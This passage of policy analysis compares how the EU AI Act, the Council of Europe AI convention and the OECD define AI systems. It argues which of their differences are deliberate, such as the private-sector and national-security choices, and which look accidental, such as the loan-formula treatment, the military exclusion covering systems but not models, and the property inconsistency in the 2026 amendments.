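The biggest reason the definitions differ is that the texts have different purposes, and most of the resulting differences are useful. A company selling recruitment software across the EU benefits from a list it can check in advance. It would be hard for a treaty to impose one list on countries as different as Japan, Ukraine and Uruguay. The convention's negotiators also deliberately kept it technology-neutral, so it has no compute threshold that could go out of date. The OECD's definition has spread partly because it contains no test of risk, so each government can add its own.

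Other differences are deliberate but much harder to defend to the people they affect. Whether a rejected job applicant can use the Council of Europe convention to challenge a private employer's AI depends on her country, because negotiators in 2024 wanted the United States to be able to sign. The national security exclusions are also deliberate and protect the powers of the governments that wrote them.

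Several differences look accidental. A loan formula is AI under the convention but may be ordinary statistics under the AI Act, and no government seems to have intended that. The difference comes from a few lines in the Commission's guidelines, which the Commission could rewrite without changing the law. The Act also kept an older OECD phrase about autonomy that the OECD had dropped, though this will seldom matter.

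A more serious example is the Act's military and security exclusion, which mentions AI systems but not models. The Commission wrote the military part of this exclusion in 2021, when the proposal had no rules for models. Lawmakers later mentioned models in the exclusions for research but not in this one. The omission may be an oversight, but a court could reasonably treat it as intentional.

The 2026 amendments added another mismatch because their rules on safety components treat damage to property inconsistently. The preamble does not explain this, although it refers to property when describing the purpose of the change.
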